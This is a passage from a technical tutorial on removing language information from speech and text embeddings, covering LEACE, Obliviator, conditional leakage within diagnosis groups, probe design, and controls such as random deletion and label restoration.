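An estimate from real data is never exactly zero, so researchers compare it with estimates from shuffled labels, again shuffling by speaker. The test's ability to detect a remaining dependence varies greatly with sample size. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* applies this test to embeddings of tweets after an attempt to remove racial dialect from them, using 20 separate samples at each of several sizes. The test detected a remaining dependence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, four of the samples of 2,000, and 13 of the samples of 5,000. If the embeddings had been independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would have been positive by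 chance. A test on a speech corpus with a few hundred speakers could easily miss a dependence this weak.

### Removing nonlinear information

Two recent methods try to make the whole distribution of the embeddings independent of an unwanted property. Both were developed on text but work on any fixed vectors.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the property gradually over several rounds. In terms of language, each round first trains a small network to turn its input $\mathbf h_i$ into a new embedding $\mathbf z$ by minimising

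$$\text{HSIC}(\mathbf z,\text{language})-\tau_1\text{HSIC}(\mathbf z,\mathbf h)-\tau_2\text{HSIC}(\mathbf z,\mathbf h_i)-\tau_3\text{HSIC}(\mathbf z,y).$$

Here $\mathbf h$ is the original embedding, $y$ is the label for the main task, such as a diagnosis, and the weights $\tau$ determine how strongly the method protects other information. If there are no task labels, the last term drops out. The method then searches for functions of $\mathbf z$ that covary strongly with the information worth keeping but have zero covariance with functions of the language label. The values of these functions of $\mathbf z$ become the input to the next round.

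On short biographies labelled by gender and profession, and on two sets of tweets labelled by dialect, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about what they would get by always guessing the most common class. The best earlier methods left accuracy 8 to 14 points higher. The loss of other information varied. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that probes identified profession from BERT embeddings with about 80% accuracy before any edit. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels and 56% if it hadn't.

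Removing an unwanted property does much more damage if the property is associated with the main task. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets in one dialect and of sad tweets in the other, then removed dialect information until probes identified the dialect 55% of the time.

| Share in the main dialect | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
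| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence. But some loss is unavoidable when diagnosis and language are associated in the data. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, and 80% of the patients speak German while 80% of the healthy speakers speak Spanish. If a detector's answers are independent of language, it can classify at most 70% of these people correctly, however good the embeddings are. Balancing the corpus before fitting the edit would avoid this limit.

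Obliviator has no mathematical guarantee, because its training may not find the best solution. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* offers a guarantee with conditions. Its method trains an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$ together on

$$\lVert\mathbf h-d(\mathbf z,\ell)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(\mathbf z,\ell),\qquad \mathbf z=e(\mathbf h),$$

where $\ell$ is the language. The decoder receives the language separately, so $\mathbf z$ doesn't have to encode it. If $\mathbf z$ is independent of language, then

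$$I(\mathbf h;\mathbf z)=H(\mathbf h\mid\ell)-H(\mathbf h\mid\mathbf z,\ell).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so $\mathbf z$ keeps as much information about the original embedding as any language-independent version could.

Under the theorem, the edit preserves everything else if $\mathbf z$ is independent of language in the whole population. The theorem doesn't prove that training achieves this independence, and the tests on tweets suggest that training didn't quite achieve it. The theory also assumes that the embedding combines language with other content that is independent of language. That assumption fails if, for example, most of the patients speak German.

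The method kept more useful information than Obliviator. With BERT embeddings of the biographies, profession accuracy was about 74% when probes identified gender about 56% of the time, even though training used no profession labels. The method estimated HSIC from batches of 16,384 texts. These experiments did not test either method on speech, and a clinical corpus with a few hundred speakers might be too small to fit them well.

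### Running a wider search

The probes should become more flexible in steps, with the same speaker groups as before:

1. Logistic regression on the edited embeddings.
2. Logistic regression on the same numbers and their squares. This can detect differences in spread, and its loss still has a single minimum.
3. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, at several kernel widths and penalties.
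4. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a recording the most common language among the embeddings closest to it. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses one alongside a linear classifier to identify 204 languages from text embeddings.
5. Neural networks with one, two and then five hidden layers, each trained from several random starting points.

A larger network can't replace the other probes. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, their networks scored at chance while a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine had, so the networks' earlier failure came from training rather than missing information. Reducing dimensions can also discard language information, so the probes are worth running both with and without it.

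Papers that report a support vector machine should name its kernel, because the kernel determines whether the classifier is linear or nonlinear, and therefore which kind of information it could have found. *Eta-WavLM* (2025), which uses a linear equation to remove speaker identity from WavLM's output, bases its claim on a support vector machine and UMAP plots.

Researchers should choose the settings and the best probe on validation speakers, then score that probe once on test speakers. Picking the highest test score would bias the result upwards, just as picking the edit with the lowest score biases it downwards.

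Another kind of test compares pairs of recordings. One version, the ABX test, needs no training. It uses triples in which recordings A and X are in the same language and B is in another, and the score is the share of triples in which X is closer to A than to B. Guessing gives 50%. *Leveraging Audio-Visual Data to Reduce the Multilingual Gap in Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2025) applies this test to language, using the cosine distance between averaged HuBERT frames. *fastabx* (2025) introduces a software library for ABX tests, with which researchers can hold one property constant and vary another. To test for language, they would keep the recording conditions constant and take X from a different speaker.

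An ABX score above chance is evidence that the embedding still encodes language, but a score at chance is only weak evidence of removal, because the distances ABX compares depend on every direction in the embedding, including those unrelated to language. Even in the worked example, which uses a single number, ABX scores only 56%, compared with 74% for the best classifier. The 56% is an average of 74% when X is German and 38% when X is Spanish. The Spanish score is low because Spanish has the wider distribution, and two values from it are often further from each other than from zero.

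A trained version is more sensitive. Researchers train a verification system on pairs labelled "same language" or "different language", then test it on pairs of new speakers, as Srivastava and colleagues did for speaker identity. Testing it on languages absent from training would also show whether the edit removed only the languages used to fit the edit.

### Deciding when to stop

If one probe can still identify language above chance, removal was incomplete, and no other probe is needed to show that. Kim and colleagues found that a linear classifier could do this after language orthogonalization, so they didn't need a nonlinear probe, which could only have shown that more information remained.

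If every probe fails, the search could go on indefinitely, so a team should set a stopping rule before it starts, and end the search when all of the following are true:

- The list includes a classifier at least as flexible as the downstream system.
- Two successive increases in flexibility haven't raised the score on validation speakers.
- The verification test and the HSIC test haven't detected language either.
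- The same probes can detect an artificial difference of a size chosen in advance.

Researchers can create the artificial difference by randomly dividing speakers of one language into two groups and increasing the spread of one group's embeddings along a few directions. If the probes can't distinguish these groups, their failure to distinguish the real languages is only weak evidence that the embeddings no longer encode language.

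Akbari and colleagues suggest also checking whether a flexible probe can fit even its own training data. After they removed gender from the biographies, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance, which suggests that the two groups' embeddings overlapped. This check needs many more examples than dimensions, since otherwise almost any probe can memorise the training set.

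### When linear removal is enough

A team may not need to remove nonlinear information if the system that uses the embeddings is linear. *LEACE* proves that when all languages have the same average embedding, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. But decisions based on a threshold can still differ between languages. In the worked example, a detector that labels everyone who scores above 1.57 as ill would flag 6% of German speakers and 30% of Spanish speakers, although both groups have an average score of zero.

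Ravfogel and colleagues prove a stronger result for yes-or-no decisions, using a stricter condition than equal averages. If no linear classifier with a threshold can predict which of two languages is spoken, then the yes-or-no outputs of a linear disease detector can't predict it either, because the detector is itself a linear classifier with a threshold. A team can check this by comparing how often its detector flags speakers of each language.

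The result doesn't extend to linear classifiers with more than two classes. In the earlier example, two numbers have matching signs in German and different signs in Spanish. A linear classifier with four classes can assign one class to each combination of signs, so its output always reveals the language. Ravfogel and colleagues construct this case to show that such a leak is possible. A classifier that sorts speakers into four diagnoses would leak this much only if its boundaries happened to follow the same pattern.

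Linear guardedness offers no such protection once the downstream system has a hidden layer, because the system can then learn the same rules as a nonlinear probe. The guarantee also does not cover speaker verification, even if the verification system only compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity multiplies the numbers in one embedding by those in another, so differences in spread between languages can still affect the error rate.

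## Looking for language within subgroups

Conditional leakage is language information that remains among people who share another label, such as a diagnosis. A probe trained on patients and healthy speakers together can miss it, scoring at chance even when language is easy to identify within each group. Such a probe can also indicate a leak where there is none.

### At chance overall, 98% within each group

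Suppose one number in an edited embedding has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of four equally large groups, with these averages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy speakers | −1 | +1 |
| Patients | +1 | −1 |

The overall average is zero in both languages, and a linear probe on the pooled data is 50% accurate. Among healthy speakers alone, a probe that predicts language B for every positive value is right 98% of the time, and the opposite rule is just as accurate among patients.

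A nonlinear probe on the pooled data does no better, because the values have the same distribution in both languages, with half clustered around −1 and half around +1. No classifier could tell the languages apart without knowing the diagnosis, and HSIC would be zero. LEACE would leave these embeddings unchanged because the languages already have the same average.

The same pattern ruins disease detection, because a detector trained on language A learns that positive values mean illness, which is right for 98% of A's speakers but only 2% of B's. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a similar case from two datasets that a single rule classifies perfectly. They add 1 to every value in one dataset and subtract 1 from every value in the other, which is equivalent to shifting embeddings by language. Both datasets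 then have the same distribution, but their classes lie in opposite orders, so any classifier's error rates on the two add up to 100%.

Real groups rarely cancel out exactly, but they do differ. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a classifier might fail to predict gender across a whole dataset of professions but still predict it among the nurses. In speech, Kim and colleagues probed the two groups separately after a language shift and found a macro-F1 of 0.76 for healthy speakers and 0.94 for patients.

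### What the diagnosis already reveals

A pooled probe can also beat chance when there is no conditional leakage. *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) combined four corpora, one per language, whose shares of patients differed widely.

| Language | Recordings | Share from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 173 | 66% |
| English | 552 | 56% |
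| Chinese | 187 | 42% |
| Spanish | 270 | 27% |

If we know only that a recording came from a patient, we have some reason to guess that the language is Greek rather than Spanish. A probe can make the same guess from an embedding that encodes only the disease.

He and colleagues call this imputation and separate it from conditional leakage. For two languages, let $\beta$ be the difference between their shares of patients. Ranking speakers by diagnosis alone then gives an AUROC of

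$$\frac12+\frac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

For Greek and Spanish, $\beta$ is 0.39 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.70. He and colleagues prove that no classifier can exceed this ceiling if the embedding adds nothing to what the diagnosis reveals about language. A pooled score above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but a score below it doesn't rule leakage out. In the two-group example, the ceiling and the pooled score are both 0.5.

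Girish and colleagues trained their embeddings against four language classifiers, none of which was given the diagnosis as input. When the share of patients differs between languages as much as it does here, such training also pushes the model to remove information about the disease, because the disease helps to predict the language. They report balancing the classes, which would prevent this if patients then made up the same share of every language.

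### Why removing language can remove the disease

He and colleagues split the relationship between embeddings and an unwanted attribute into two parts. For speech, let $z$ be 1 for German and 0 for Spanish, and let $q$ be the share of patients in the data. Among patients, $r_1$ is the share who speak German, $\mathbf m_1$ the average embedding and $\mathbf c_1$ the covariance between embedding and language. For healthy speakers, the same quantities are $r_0$, $\mathbf m_0$ and $\mathbf c_0$. Then

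$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf h,z)=\underbrace{(1-q)\,\mathbf c_0+q\,\mathbf c_1}_{\text{language within groups}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(\mathbf m_1-\mathbf m_0)}_{\text{language through diagnosis}} .$$

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero, so the two parts on the right must cancel. Suppose German is more common among patients than among healthy speakers, and the average embeddings of patients and healthy speakers still differ. Then the second part is not zero, so the first isn't either. In at least one group, German and Spanish speakers must therefore have different average embeddings, and a linear probe can use that difference to predict language.

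This gives He and colleagues' main theorem. When language and diagnosis are associated, linear guardedness can't hold both overall and within each diagnosis unless the embeddings lose their linear disease signal. The same limit applies to nonlinear removal. Even if an embedding is independent of language overall, any score computed from it that carries information about the disease must depend on language within at least one diagnosis.

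Take the corpus from the previous section, with equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, in which 80% of the patients speak German and 80% of the healthy speakers speak Spanish. Let one number average +1 in patients and −1 in healthy speakers, whatever their language, with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is no conditional leakage, but the average is +0.6 for German and −0.6 for Spanish. If this is the whole embedding, mean projection deletes it and the disease signal with it. A language shift computed from all speakers, which moves both averages to zero, has a different effect:

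| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| German patients | +1 | +0.4 |
| Spanish patients | +1 | +1.6 |
| German healthy speakers | −1 | −1.6 |
| Spanish healthy speakers | −1 | −0.4 |

The edit lowers the accuracy of the best disease detector from 98% to 83%. Among patients, it raises the balanced accuracy of a language probe from 50% to 88%, so it has created conditional leakage. Hernandez et al. and Kim et al. avoid this mistake by fitting their corrections only to healthy speakers. Here, a shift fitted this way would change nothing, because the languages' averages for healthy speakers are already equal.

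The 70% limit in the previous section showed that even perfect removal makes some errors unavoidable when the shares of patients differ. On test sets with the Greek and Spanish shares above, a detector whose answers are independent of language must have error rates that add up to at least 39 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser but more general bound of this kind. When they trained digit recognisers adversarially to work on a new dataset, accuracy on that dataset rose quickly at first, then slowly fell as training continued. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that seek such overall invariance fundamentally flawed when label shares differ, and proposes matching distributions within each class instead.

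### Removing language within each diagnosis

He and colleagues adapted LEACE to this goal. Their task-conditional LEACE computes

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\Sigma^{1/2}P_C\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu),$$

where $P_C$ projects onto the directions spanned by $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf c_0$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf c_1$. Ordinary LEACE deletes the direction in which the languages differ overall, whereas this version deletes the directions in which they differ among healthy speakers and among patients. On the fitting data, both languages then have the same average embedding within each diagnosis.

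Fitting the method requires every speaker's language and diagnosis, but applying it to a new recording requires neither. With two languages and two diagnoses, the only case He and colleagues studied, it deletes at most two directions. In general, it deletes at most $G(K-1)$ directions for $K$ languages and $G$ diagnoses, so the limit is four for three languages and two diagnoses.

The edit is designed to leave in place any information about language that can be inferred from the diagnosis. In the 80/20 example, it would change nothing, and a pooled language probe would still be right 79% of the time. In the two-group example, it would delete the number, along with a disease signal that has opposite signs in the two languages.

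Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) pursued the same goal during training. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, they repeatedly refit LEACE while training an encoder, to reduce differences within each class of the main task. According to He and colleagues, the method uses each new example's predicted class to choose its projection, so a wrong prediction would lead to the wrong projection.

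Adversarial training can also condition on the main task's label. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary receives the true label as well as the model's output, so information that the label already provides doesn't help it. On a dataset of personal attributes, this method made error rates nearly equal for men and women and lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

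Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, gave their adversary a separate component for each class. They measured fairness as 100% minus the gap between groups in the share of each class that the model correctly identifies. Their method improved fairness over ordinary adversarial training from 92.9% to 95.2% on tweets and from 62.0% to 63.7% on biographies, with no loss of average accuracy. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. The ordinary adversary's fairness on tweets, for example, had a standard deviation of about 4 points across runs.

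Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead reduce the overlap between the unwanted property and the task before applying an existing removal method. This raised accuracy in the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, at similar levels of leakage. The theorem still applies, however, so if the two labels are associated, any linear task signal that survives complete linear removal comes with conditional leakage.

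### Chest tubes and face photographs

The best evidence on conditional leakage comes from images. He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The main task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

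The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Unless the row names a probe, the score comes from whichever of a logistic regression and a small network did better on validation data.

| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images pooled | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
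| Tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the tube fairly well from the LEACE embeddings, even though the embeddings would have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the pooled score of 0.804 was below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone.

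LEACE also made the main task much harder for a linear probe, especially for typical patients. The AUROC for distinguishing a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For an untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. In speech, if most patients speak German and most healthy speakers speak Spanish, the equivalent is that German-speaking patients become hard to distinguish from healthy Spanish speakers.

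Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and had almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Its pooled score was higher than LEACE's, so a team that checked only pooled scores would have rated it worse at hiding the tube. Neither method hid the tube from the small network.

He and colleagues also tested a method that regresses the embeddings on the attribute and subtracts the prediction, which is much like subtracting a language shift computed from all speakers. This raised the small network's score within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944, as we would expect from the 80/20 example. The score also rose for two other image models.

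These results concern one pair of labels from one hospital, so He and colleagues repeated the main tests on the 85 pairs of face attributes described earlier. After LEACE, the average AUROC within groups was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

A pooled test with a small network would also have detected most of that leakage. Its pooled and within-group scores differed by only about 0.003 on average, because most of the attribute pairs were weakly associated. Separating the groups made more difference with logistic regression. A logistic regression that also received the task label scored 0.579 within groups on embeddings from CLIP, one of the four models, and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

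The benefit of task-conditional LEACE also depended on the association. In that third, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on comparisons between photographs that differed in the hidden attribute. In the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. Across all pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

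### Choosing what to remove

Removing language from the pooled data suits embeddings that a team will share with people who must not infer the language at all, even through the diagnosis. It doesn't require diagnosis labels, so it also suits embeddings with no fixed purpose, which have no task label to define the groups. It fits a policy of flagging the same share of speakers in every language. Ravfogel and colleagues aimed for a predictor that is oblivious to the unwanted property, but acknowledged that this doesn't generally equalise error rates.

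For a disease detector, equal error rates usually matter more than equal selection rates. If patients' embeddings have the same distribution in every language, and healthy speakers' embeddings do too, then any detector that uses only the embedding has the same sensitivity and specificity in every language. Equal average embeddings within each diagnosis guarantee only that a linear detector's average score for that diagnosis is the same in every language. To show why equal selection rates aren't enough, Han and colleagues repeat the example of an employer who chooses carefully from one group of applicants and at random from another, but accepts the same share of each. A detector could likewise flag the same share of German and Spanish speakers, but flag the right people in German and arbitrary people in Spanish.

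Removing language only within each diagnosis treats the association between language and diagnosis as legitimate, but in clinical speech that association often reflects how speakers were recruited. In the corpora above, two thirds of the older Greek speakers have Alzheimer's disease, which is not the rate among older Greek speakers in general. To correct for this, the team can weight or select speakers before fitting the edit so that patients make up the same share of every language. The two goals then no longer conflict, because language can't be predicted from diagnosis. Balancing doesn't remove conditional leakage, as the two-group example shows, so the team still has to test for it.

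Balancing is impossible when the training set has no patients who speak the target language. In Hernandez and colleagues' corpora, patients make up half of the speakers in every language, but their main experiment leaves the target language's patients out of training. Language and diagnosis are therefore associated in the training set. Overall removal fitted to that set would tend to remove disease signal, and within-diagnosis removal would have no target-language patients to fit to. Fitting only to healthy speakers avoids both problems but assumes that language affects patients' embeddings in the same way as it affects healthy speakers'.

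For speaker verification, the relevant groups are individual speakers. A bilingual speaker's embedding should not change when they switch languages, but embeddings can differ between a German speaker and a Spanish speaker, since the difference helps tell them apart. The test therefore needs to compare each bilingual speaker's embeddings across languages.

### Running the test

The procedure extends the earlier one with three groups of speakers:

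1. Divide the speakers so that each group contains every combination of language and diagnosis, and fit the edit on the first group.
2. Train a separate language probe for each diagnosis on the second group's edited embeddings.
3. Test each probe on people in the third group with the same diagnosis, and report each score separately.

A single linear probe with the diagnosis as an extra input can't replace separate probes. It has to use the same weights for patients and healthy speakers, so it scores 50% in the two-group example. The logistic regression that He and colleagues used had this form, so its scores may understate the linear leakage within each diagnosis. Training a probe on healthy speakers and testing it on patients can't replace separate probes either. That probe would be right 2% of the time in the two-group example, which someone might mistake for successful removal.

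Patients and healthy speakers can have different mixes of languages, so each diagnosis needs its own chance level unless the score is balanced accuracy. For a permutation test, researchers should shuffle the language labels only among speakers with the same diagnosis, to preserve the association between language and diagnosis.

Averaging the scores across diagnoses can hide language information that remains in one group, especially if there are few patients. With three languages and 50 test patients, a score of 33% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of every combination of attribute and task label to fit an edit. Hernandez and colleagues' corpora contain 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers for each of Czech and Spanish, so meeting that requirement would use all of them and leave nobody for the probe.

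The X-ray results show why the edit should be tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. Only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When He and colleagues included the test images in the fit, a logistic regression detecting the tube among patients without a pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.502, essentially chance. When they tested new patients, the AUROC was 0.651, slightly worse than the 0.608 for ordinary LEACE.

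## Checking what else the removal changed

Multiplying every embedding by zero removes all language information and drops every language probe to chance, but it also makes the embeddings useless. Real edits do less damage, but a language probe can't measure how much they do. Researchers need other tests to find out what else an edit removed, and whether a change in a downstream system's performance came from losing language or something else.

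### Tasks the edit should spare

The most direct test is to train new probes for other properties, such as the speaker's identity or the speech sounds, on the embeddings from before and after the edit. Naowarat and colleagues call damage to these properties interference and measure it as the new probe's error rate on the edited embeddings. They also probe the deleted part of the embedding by itself. If a probe can predict another property from that part, the edit removed some information about that property, even if the rest of the embedding retains enough for a probe to predict it well.

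The damage can depend on how many directions an edit deletes. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to delete gender from BERT, a text model. This took one direction, and profession remained as easy to predict as before. Deleting profession, which has 28 classes and takes more directions, made gender harder to predict. A diagnosis usually has two classes, like gender, so an edit that deletes many language directions could damage information about the diagnosis while leaving information about speech sounds almost intact.

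Naowarat and colleagues deleted up to 500 of HuBERT's 768 directions to remove speaker identity, and probes still recognised speech sounds well. They conclude, however, that removing all linear information about the speaker would make speech sounds harder to recognise.

Speaker verification can lose more accuracy. When Olijslager and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide demographic information in speaker embeddings, verification became less accurate. A second method hid more of the information but made verification much worse.

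When an edit is meant to remove language, researchers should run these tests within each language. If a vowel occurs only in the German recordings, a probe trained on all the languages together can use language to help recognise it. The probe's accuracy may then fall even if the edit removes only language and leaves the information about vowels intact.

### Deleting random directions instead

Any edit discards some information, so a downstream system may get worse even if the target property didn't matter to it. Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's internal vectors, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much its output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a control that deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random.

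In one study, researchers used nullspace projection to remove six grammatical and related properties from BERT's 768-number vectors, then measured how often the model predicted the right word. The model was right about 94% of the time before any properties were removed.

| Property | Directions deleted | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
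| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the basic part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by only 4.5, so most of the loss came from the particular directions deleted. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy from 94% to 7%, but random deletion lowered it nearly as much. Without that control, the drop would have looked like the strongest evidence in the table.

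### Matching the size of the edit

Deleting the same number of directions doesn't change the embeddings by the same amount. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the deleted directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the edit removes a share

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(U^\top\Sigma U)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

of their variance. For $k$ random directions out of $d$, this share averages $k/d$, so ten random directions out of 1,024 hold about 1% of the variance. Ten language directions might hold 20%, and deleting them could then do more harm simply because the edit is larger.

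To account for size, *Refit the Probe* disregards results for a single deleted direction unless its energy, or average squared size, is at least three times that of a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of text models, adds vectors instead of deleting directions, and gives its random vectors the same length as the language vector. When the researchers used the language vector to push a small Qwen model away from Chinese, the share of Chinese characters in its output fell to 0.1%. With a random vector, the share was 86.6%.

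High-variance directions found without language labels, described earlier as a control for probes, can also serve as a control here. If deleting them changes the downstream score as much as deleting the language directions does, the effect may have little to do with language. But languages often differ along high-variance directions, so deleting these may also remove language information. Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the difference between a text's translations lay along ten high-variance directions and along ten directions based on language averages. At the layers they singled out, the high-variance directions captured slightly more, with 26.5% versus 24.0% in R1-Distill and 34.6% versus 32.8% in GLM-Z1.

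A cleaner version of this control would subtract each language's average before looking for high-variance directions, so that differences between the averages can't affect which directions are chosen.

### Giving the label back

If an edit removed only the target property, supplying that property directly should restore the system's performance. In their selectivity control, Elazar and colleagues attached a short vector representing the correct label to each edited vector and retrained BERT's output layer. After they removed the basic part of speech, restoring it raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%. For grammatical relations, accuracy rose from 7.1% to only 73.8%, so that edit must have removed other useful information too.

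The labels and extra training also improved the unedited model by three or four points, so a return to the original 94% is not a full recovery. The edited system should be compared with an unedited one that receives the same labels and training.

In clinical speech, restoring the language label can raise a detector's accuracy without restoring its ability to detect disease. In the corpus described earlier, 80% of patients speak German, 80% of healthy speakers speak Spanish, and a single number detects the disease with 98% accuracy. Mean projection deletes that number, which reduces the detector's accuracy to 50%. Restoring the language label and retraining the detector raises accuracy to 80%, because language alone predicts the diagnosis that often. The original detector used only the disease signal, which the label does not restore. On a test set where patients make up the same share of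 each language, the retrained detector's accuracy would still be 50%.

### Three removal methods under the same controls

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with different removal methods. The table gives the share of words that BERT predicted correctly, which was 94.1% before any edit.

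| Property and method | Directions deleted | Property removed | Random deletion | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Grammatical relation, mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Grammatical relation, LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Detailed part of speech, nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
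| Detailed part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Detailed part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Basic part of speech, nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Basic part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Basic part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Mean projection and LEACE passed both controls for every property. Random deletion of the same size hardly affected BERT, and restoring the label repaired the damage. Nullspace projection failed the random-deletion control for two properties because random deletion did more harm than the real edit.

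That failure is partly an artefact of how many random directions were deleted. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 779 random directions almost certainly removes everything, and deleting 765 leaves three dimensions. The directions found by nullspace projection overlapped, so deleting them removed fewer dimensions. The test data had 739 independent dimensions, and the edit removed 629 of them in one case and 617 in the other. A fairer random control would have removed the same number of dimensions as the edit. This mismatch probably also explains why Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier result for detailed parts of speech. In that earlier test, Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 random directions, and BERT still predicted 56.5% of words.

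The newer methods still do better on other measurements. For grammatical relations, the average cosine between original and edited vectors was 0.31 with nullspace projection, 0.83 with mean projection and 0.92 with LEACE. These results come from single runs on one model, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say the repeat runs they did gave similar results.

The choice of method also changes how important a property appears. When information about basic part of speech was removed, BERT lost 21 points with nullspace projection, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, although all three methods brought a linear probe's score for that property close to or below the score for guessing the most common class.

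### How repeated projection can erase the disease

Nullspace projection can damage other information even when the embedding keeps it neatly apart from language. Kumar and colleagues prove this using the lemma described earlier, which shows that a language probe can give weight to features unrelated to language. Let $\mathbf z_p$ be the language features, $\mathbf z_m$ the disease features, and $\mathbf w=(\mathbf w_m,\mathbf w_p)$ the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. One round of projection changes the disease features to

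$$\mathbf z_m'=\mathbf z_m-(\mathbf w_m\cdot\mathbf z_m+\mathbf w_p\cdot\mathbf z_p)\,\mathbf w_m .$$

If neither part of $\mathbf w$ is zero, the new disease features depend on language. Each round $k$ also shortens the embedding:

$$\lVert\mathbf z^{(k)}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf z^{(k-1)}\rVert^2-\big(\mathbf w^{(k)}\cdot\mathbf z^{(k-1)}\big)^2 .$$

A round shortens the embedding whenever the new probe's direction isn't a combination of earlier ones and the embedding has some component along it. After enough rounds, the embedding's length may reach zero.

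Suppose one number encodes language and another encodes disease, and the training data have led the language probe to give the first number twice as much weight as the second. New speakers from four groups then change as follows:

| Group | Language number | Disease number | Disease number after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patients | +1 | +0.4 | −0.08 |
| German healthy speakers | +1 | −0.4 | −0.72 |
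| Spanish patients | −1 | +0.4 | +0.72 |
| Spanish healthy speakers | −1 | −0.4 | +0.08 |

Before the edit, a detector that labels everyone with a positive disease number as ill is always right and doesn't use language. After the edit, the same detector labels all the Spanish speakers ill and all the German speakers healthy, and its accuracy falls to 50%. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the detector had been using language.

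The table doesn't show the language number after the edit, but it is still positive for German speakers and negative for Spanish ones. A new probe therefore identifies the language perfectly, so the method runs a second round. Because each embedding has only two numbers, that round deletes everything that remains.

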